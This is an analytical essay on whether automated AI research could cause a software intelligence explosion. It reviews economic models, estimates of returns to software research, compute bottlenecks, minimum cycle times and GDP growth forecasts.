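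The evidence comes from optimisation problems. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent tune the training of a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes, of which about 20 worked and together cut training time by about 11%. Most were adjustments to settings. In a public contest to train a similar model quickly, a new training method from human researchers cut the time by 21%, while two AI contributions cut it by about 1% each.

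These examples show what agents could do in early 2026, and the model predicts that later agents will be able to find ideas that these could not. The best reply to the argument is also that AI research makes agents more capable as well as cheaper, so each round of discoveries may help build agents that can make harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty state the condition in terms of METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete. Improvement becomes explosive if each doubling of the time horizon leads to more than one doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many useful ideas are just beyond what current agents can find. If there are too few, progress could stall even if many more useful ideas remain that only much more capable agents could find.

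Under this model, estimating r from past progress is also risky. Human researchers found both shallow and deep improvements, so their record doesn't show how quickly a large population of agents would use up the shallow ones.

So far the gains look uneven. METR's August 2026 research note *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* reports disproportionate growth in the discovery of security flaws, and describes the lack of a significant speedup in overall progress as somewhat puzzling. One possible explanation is that AI is better at finding some kinds of ideas than others. Another is that people have spent far more on the search for security flaws.

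### Experiments need chips

However good AI researchers' ideas are, they still have to be tested, and testing AI software requires chips. If extra thinking can't replace experiments, a fixed stock of chips will limit progress no matter how many AI researchers there are. Suppose chips account for half of research spending and the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour is 0.5. Then even unlimited labour would at most double research effort.

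In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what a software explosion would require in each case, assuming AI can fully replace human researchers.

| Elasticity between research chips and labour | Condition for a software explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r × labour's weight in research > 1 |
| Below 1 | β < 0, so ideas get easier to find |

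If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires a condition so strong that, if it held, human researchers could set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this condition implausible.

They then estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using how each company changed its mix of chips and staff when their relative price changed. Over this period computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If computation and staff were poor substitutes, the share spent on staff would have grown instead. The resulting estimate is an elasticity of 2.58, which makes a software explosion look possible.

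Their other specification counts experiments instead of raw computation. Leading models have grown enormously, so an experiment at close to full size costs far more than it used to. The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages, but companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to chips. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

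So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether AI research needs a given amount of computation or a given number of near-frontier experiments, and they can't show which it needs. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of each company's training computation every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption practically fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that their estimate of its effect in particular could be badly wrong. Many of the wage figures are also guesses.

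The usual reply to the compute argument is that good researchers waste fewer experiments and learn more from small ones. If a trial a thousandth of the size gives the same information, the same chips allow a thousand times as many trials. A fixed advantage doesn't remove the bottleneck, but one that keeps growing as AI improves could. In *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, Cunningham (2025) argues that this depends on the structure of the problem. If good ideas are scattered at random, researchers can't replace testing with thinking, but if the ideas follow a pattern that a clever researcher can learn, AI could help a great deal. AI research surely has some such pattern, since experience with small models does inform the design of large ones, but how far the pattern extends is an open question.

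Some experiments also take a long time no matter how many chips are available. Benjamin Jones gives the example of an AI that needs a larger particle collider to choose between its theories. AI software research faces no obstacle quite like that, but training a large model still takes months.

### A minimum time per cycle

When r is above 1, the software-only equation reaches infinity because its doubling times can shrink without limit. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) asks what changes if each round of improvement takes a minimum time, which he calls the generation time.

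If a round takes at least a month, at most twelve fit into a year. Each makes a finite improvement, so the total is finite, however large the improvements become. AI could reach infinity at a finite date only by completing infinitely many rounds before then, which requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough. Rounds of 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on add up to 4 years. Rounds of 1 year, half a year, a third of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum has no limit, so they never produce a singularity.

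None of this predicts that progress will fizzle. Suppose each round takes a month and capability grows by 10% in the first round, 20% in the second, and ten percentage points more in each round after that. Capability would be about 300 times higher after one year and 80 million times higher after two. It would eventually grow faster than any exponential but still be finite on every date. Aghion and colleagues had already distinguished such "Type I" explosions, in which growth rates rise without bound, from "Type II" explosions, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

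Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around a model in seconds, but improving the model's training takes months, and a successor to today's chipmaking technology could take decades. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate while AI shortened the cycle, then continue at a fast but steady exponential rate once the cycle could get no shorter, and finally level off as AI approached some limit.

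Defenders of the hyperbolic models can accept nearly all of this. Hardly anyone believes that technology will become infinite, and a hyperbolic curve could still describe much of the rise before it breaks down. In practice, the length of the shortest possible cycle matters more than whether the model has a singularity.

### From AI progress to GDP

Fast AI progress need not mean fast economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline. This would still be a big change, since growth of 4.7% a year doubles income in 15 years, though growth of 16.6% would multiply it by ten over the same period.

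Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Their argument is that double-digit growth needs five things at once:

- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on scarce physical goods or services in which they want a human being.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value.
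- Automated research makes technology itself grow explosively.

Benjamin Jones adds that new technology has to displace old equipment and jobs, and the owners and workers affected will resist. He also notes that many services don't improve just because a machine provides them. A self-driving taxi saves the cost of a driver but doesn't get the passenger through traffic any faster.

Davidson replied to Jones that incomes could rise enormously without any radically new products. Average world output was about $10,000 per person, and some people already consume more than $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would take a hundredfold increase, equivalent to 30% growth for 18 years. He says this wouldn't need much new infrastructure, but that is hard to believe for the houses and cars that rich people buy. His claim is more plausible for medical advice, tutoring and legal help, where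 skilled labour is the scarce input and AI could supply far more of it. The prices of these services would fall as they became plentiful, though.

A stronger answer to Moll and Imas is that double-digit growth doesn't need all five conditions. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, building AI workers is enough even without explosive technology growth. But those workers must be able to replace people in nearly every job, including physical ones. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how soon machines can do physical work cheaply and how quickly firms adopt them. Over a period as short as 10 to 15 years, experience with earlier technologies favours Moll and Imas, but it is a much weaker guide to what happens once such machines exist.

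Moll has publicly bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet is a loose test of the 4–5% baseline forecast, because Moll would still win if growth reached 12%, which would refute the forecast.

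## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

The software-only loop requires an r above 1. The US economy's r is about 0.32, but we can't apply that figure to AI, because r depends on the unit used to measure technology.

Suppose we measure technology as B = A^k instead of A. B grows k times as fast as A, and A^(−β) equals B^(−β/k), so Jones's equation becomes

growth of B = k × θ × B^(−β/k) × S^λ

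The research is unchanged, but the exponent becomes β/k and r is multiplied by k. For example, a chip with four times as many transistors per square millimetre has only twice as many along each edge. If we count along the edge, k is 1/2 and the r of 5 for chips becomes 2.5.

For the software-only loop, A must be measured so that doubling it lets the same chips do twice as much research. TFP doesn't measure A this way, and nobody knows how to convert between the two measures. If each doubling of TFP corresponded to four doublings of AI research labour, an r of 0.32 would become about 1.3, even though ideas would be no easier to find.

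### Would AI researchers do better than people?

The economists' figures also come from human researchers, and part of the fall in research productivity may be due to a decline in those researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, found that the share of the US workforce doing research has tripled since the 1960s, mainly because far more people go to college. People who left research for other graduate jobs had lower earnings than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career are less able than the average researcher. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

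This kind of decline stops once the research share of the workforce stops rising, so it shouldn't count towards β. Excluding it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high and raises the economy's r from 0.32 to about 0.6. An AI company could avoid this decline by running more copies of its best model. However, the adjusted r is still below 1 and is still based on TFP.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, give two more reasons why AI researchers might face better returns. Human researchers have separate brains and communicate slowly, but extra computing power can go into one larger, well-integrated system, so λ might be higher. Ideas may also get harder to find partly because new ones combine more old ideas than a person can keep in mind. If so, large models might face a lower β. Both effects are plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate their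 size.

They also describe two ways progress could be slower. Research may depend on information that only real economic activity generates, in which case a huge population of AI researchers would run short of it. The economic data also give only the ratio of λ to β, so both could be close to zero. Progress would then have a maximum speed no matter how many researchers worked on it, and automation would only help it reach that speed sooner.

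### Dividing one growth rate by another

Most estimates therefore apply the steady-growth formula to AI software's own record:

r = growth of software efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

*Estimating Idea Production* calls this the naive method, suitable for rough estimates. Tadepalli (2026) applies it to recent data in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He puts continuously compounded annual growth at 0.92 for efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) and 0.86 for staff at leading AI companies (about 2.4-fold). Dividing the first rate by the second gives r = 1.07, barely above the threshold. His range for efficiency growth, 0.42 to 2.02, would give an r between 0.49 and 2.35.

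The method assumes that software has been improving at a constant rate. If progress is still speeding up in response to a recent jump in hiring, the ratio understates r. That is a real possibility, since the staff figures cover the hiring boom after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. How long progress takes to catch up depends on β. At this pace, progress would close half the gap in about nine months if β were 1, but in three years if β were 0.25.

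The 0.92 is itself a weighted average of four quite different measurements:

| What the measurement covers | Growth per year | Weight | r if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation to run a model at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Computation to train a language model to a fixed standard | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to a fixed standard | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
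| Language-model training gains that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The measurement in the first row is the most relevant, because the cost of running AI determines how many AI researchers can run on a given stock of chips. It is also the newest, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the prices of a small set of openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Raw prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen far faster, by 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but those declines also reflect hardware, pricing decisions and spending more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

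The last row comes from a separate study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If such gains become available mainly because companies keep building bigger computers, many of them would disappear once the stock of chips was fixed. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and validate.

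Small changes to the weights move r across the threshold. Weighting all four measurements equally gives an r of 0.92, and dropping the last one raises it to 1.19.

### Estimates by domain

The early estimates came from other kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, because its developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. They converted these gains in chess rating into the extra computing time that would have given the same improvement, and measured research effort by the number of tests of proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports an estimate for r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the data don't rule out a value of 1.

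For four other kinds of software, the only data were an average rate of improvement and a count of people publishing on the subject. Each estimate comes from updating a deliberately vague prior on that single data point. The central estimates were all above 1, but none was statistically distinguishable from 1. The computer vision estimate concerns the cost of training, and the reinforcement learning estimate concerns how much data a system needs. A threshold of 1 isn't exactly right for these two, because neither concerns the cost of running AI.

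Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson drew on these results in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They also roughly estimated an r of about 4 for algorithms in general, whose efficiency improved by a median of 28% a year while the number of US programmers and computing graduates grew by about 7%. Because better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, they raised the estimates to a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips.

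Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments explicit in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), starting from the figure for computer vision:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Chips for experiments stop growing | 3 |
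| No larger computers on which to try new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

The second step converts training efficiency into numbers of AI researchers, assuming that one doubling of efficiency is worth two doublings of researchers (k = 2). The evidence for this is thin. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Without this step, the calculation gives 0.6. Davidson and Houlden use a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

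Ho and Parker Whitfill later used counts of published papers to estimate returns of 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision.

| Estimate | Software | r | Range | Measure of research effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Idea Production* | Chess engine | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Tests of proposed changes |
| Eth and Davidson, before allowing for fixed chips | Several kinds | – | 1–4 | Mostly researchers |
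| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Researchers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff at AI companies |

The central estimates are fairly close together, but several of them reuse the same data on computer vision, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The ranges are also not directly comparable, because some are statistical intervals while Davidson and Houlden's is a judgement.

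Epoch AI gives the chess result the most weight because its data are the best, and concludes that the evidence for a software-only explosion isn't strong. Eth and Davidson give more weight to software that resembles modern AI and consider an explosion reasonably likely. Both approaches are defensible, since chess engines are a poor proxy for language models, but a good time series like the one for chess is better evidence than a single average growth rate.

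### What counts as research effort

Estimates of r depend on which researchers are counted, and it is unclear which ones should be. A narrow count, such as staff at a few leading companies, grows quickly because those companies started with very few. A broad count grows more slowly and gives a higher r. Tadepalli notes that the number of research and engineering staff across the sector grows by only about 23% a year. If that were the right measure of effort, r would be about 4.4 instead of 1.07.

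Counts of research input also miss ideas that come from elsewhere. Modern language models use residual connections, which came largely from computer vision research, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind them. Counting only company staff likewise excludes the academics whose ideas the companies use. Both omissions probably make r look too low, since academic research has grown more slowly than the companies have. Rapid hiring may have the same effect if it has lowered researchers' average ability, as Ekerdt and Wu describe for the wider economy.

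Leaving out computation biases r in the opposite direction, probably by more. AI companies have been adding chips even faster than staff, so some of the progress credited to researchers came from running more experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that chips make up about two thirds of research spending. Counting chips as an input raises the growth of research effort from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year, which lowers Tadepalli's r to 0.80.

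With chips fixed, only the labour part of research effort can grow. In Whitfill and Wu's middle case, where the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, we multiply r by labour's weight in research, about a third. That lowers the 0.80 to 0.27 and Ho and Whitfill's own 1.89 to 0.63. Every central estimate in the table would then be too low for an explosion except Davidson and Houlden's, which already includes a correction for fixed chips.

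Their correction is much smaller, though, a cut from 4 to 3. Their model gives labour a weight of one half, which would imply a cut from 4 to 2 if chips for experiments had grown as fast as staff. The final figure would then be 0.8 instead of 1.2. They defend the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, and that companies can't run many more of those than before. But if near-frontier experiments matter most, extra researchers may be almost useless without more of them, as Whitfill and Wu found in the specification (one of two) that used these experiments as an input.

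An input measure should at least predict progress better than assuming that research effort has no effect (λ = 0), but *Estimating Idea Production* finds that many do not. This doesn't show that research has no effect, because effort and technology both tend to rise smoothly over time, which makes it hard to show that one caused the other.

### Why efficiency isn't enough

Tadepalli, who works at the AI policy institute GovAI, has a more fundamental objection to using a single r. The standard model treats many weak researchers as equivalent to a few strong ones. It implies that enough first-year computing students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and that enough copies of a mediocre AI could do the work of a much better one.

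His model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do, so doing one of those tasks better counts as efficiency too. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If we measure AI labour by the number of human researchers it could replace, two limits apply:

research effort ≤ human researchers + AI labour

research effort ≤ human researchers × (human share)^(−1 ÷ (1 − σ))

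The second limit is the familiar ceiling set by the tasks that only people can do, with σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, below 1. Greater efficiency raises the first limit, and greater capability raises the second. Efficiency without capability leaves research waiting for people to do their part. Capability without efficiency spreads the same AI labour over more tasks, so each task gets less of it. A software intelligence explosion therefore needs both of these ratios to be above 1:

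efficiency returns = growth of efficiency ÷ growth of research effort

capability returns = rate at which the human share shrinks ÷ ((1 − σ) × growth of research effort)

The efficiency returns are the 1.07 given earlier. The capability returns are harder to estimate because there is no public list showing which AI research tasks AI can do. Tadepalli instead uses METR's time horizon, measured at a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a continuous growth rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more computation.

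To turn longer horizons into a smaller human share, he assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. He then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. METR has timed skilled people on 96 of its tasks, and among the longer ones, the share of working hours in tasks above a given length falls by about 60% each time that length doubles. Each doubling of the horizon therefore automates about 60% of the remaining human work, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.31. The human share shrinks at

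1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 = 1.16 a year

With σ = 0.61, dividing by (1 − 0.61) × 0.86 gives capability returns of about 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22.

The estimate of 3.45 satisfies the condition by a wide margin, but it relies on little data. Tadepalli fits the exponent to tasks that took people more than four hours. Only 15 of the 96 tasks did, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Fitting it to tasks of more than one hour lowers the exponent from 1.31 to 0.52 and capability returns from 3.45 to about 1.4. Setting σ to zero instead also gives returns of about 1.4. Making both changes gives about 0.5, which fails the condition. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real research lacks, so AI may be taking over research more slowly than its time horizon suggests.

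Tadepalli then drew all six inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 49% |
| Only the capability condition holds | 37% |
| Only the efficiency condition holds | 7% |
| Neither holds | 7% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% isn't the probability of an explosion. He chose the distributions to cover the published evidence, and different choices would give a different percentage. Because the central value of the efficiency returns is so close to 1, even the weights on the four efficiency measurements affect the percentage a great deal. The 49% also doesn't account for the chance that the model is wrong.

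In the model, chips only run AI researchers and experiments need none, so the bottleneck that worries Whitfill and Wu can't arise. This probably makes an explosion look too likely. Other omissions have the opposite effect. The model never reaches full automation, and it treats an AI with far better judgement than any human about which research to pursue as just a more efficient one. The data also cover different periods. Staff growth is measured largely since late 2022, and the cost of running AI only since April 2024.

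The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, since it held in 80% of draws and doesn't depend on whether either ratio is above 1. Tadepalli also calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency growth would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. That ranking applies only within his model, which leaves out experiments. If they were included, how well AI labour can replace them might well matter more.

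### Forecasts and experiments

Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that full automation of AI research would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year through software alone, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their forecast depends on r, on how much automation initially speeds up research (a factor of 2 to 32), and on how much software can still improve (a factor of a million to 10^16). The last range in particular involves a lot of guesswork.

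Ho and Whitfill doubt that more modelling of this kind will help much, because they argue that both the data and the model are too weak. Economists designed Jones's equation for research inputs that grow by a few percent a year, whereas a software explosion would multiply them many times within a few years. Ho and Whitfill would rather see experiments. A company could give its researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and see how much each discovers, which would show how much a fixed stock of chips limits research. Researchers could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and how much of the progress credited to better algorithms comes from better data.

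I think they are right about the priority, because allowing for experiments changes r by more than most of the published estimates differ from each other.

A convincing test at the largest scale needs as much computing power as a leading AI company's training runs, so few organisations could run one.

AI companies could also publish more of what they already measure. Tadepalli writes that in 2026 Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted Anthropic's work on developing models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. By repeating such a survey over time, researchers could measure the shrinking human share directly instead of inferring it from time horizons. Outsiders can't yet do this because Anthropic has published only the overall shares and other companies report different statistics.
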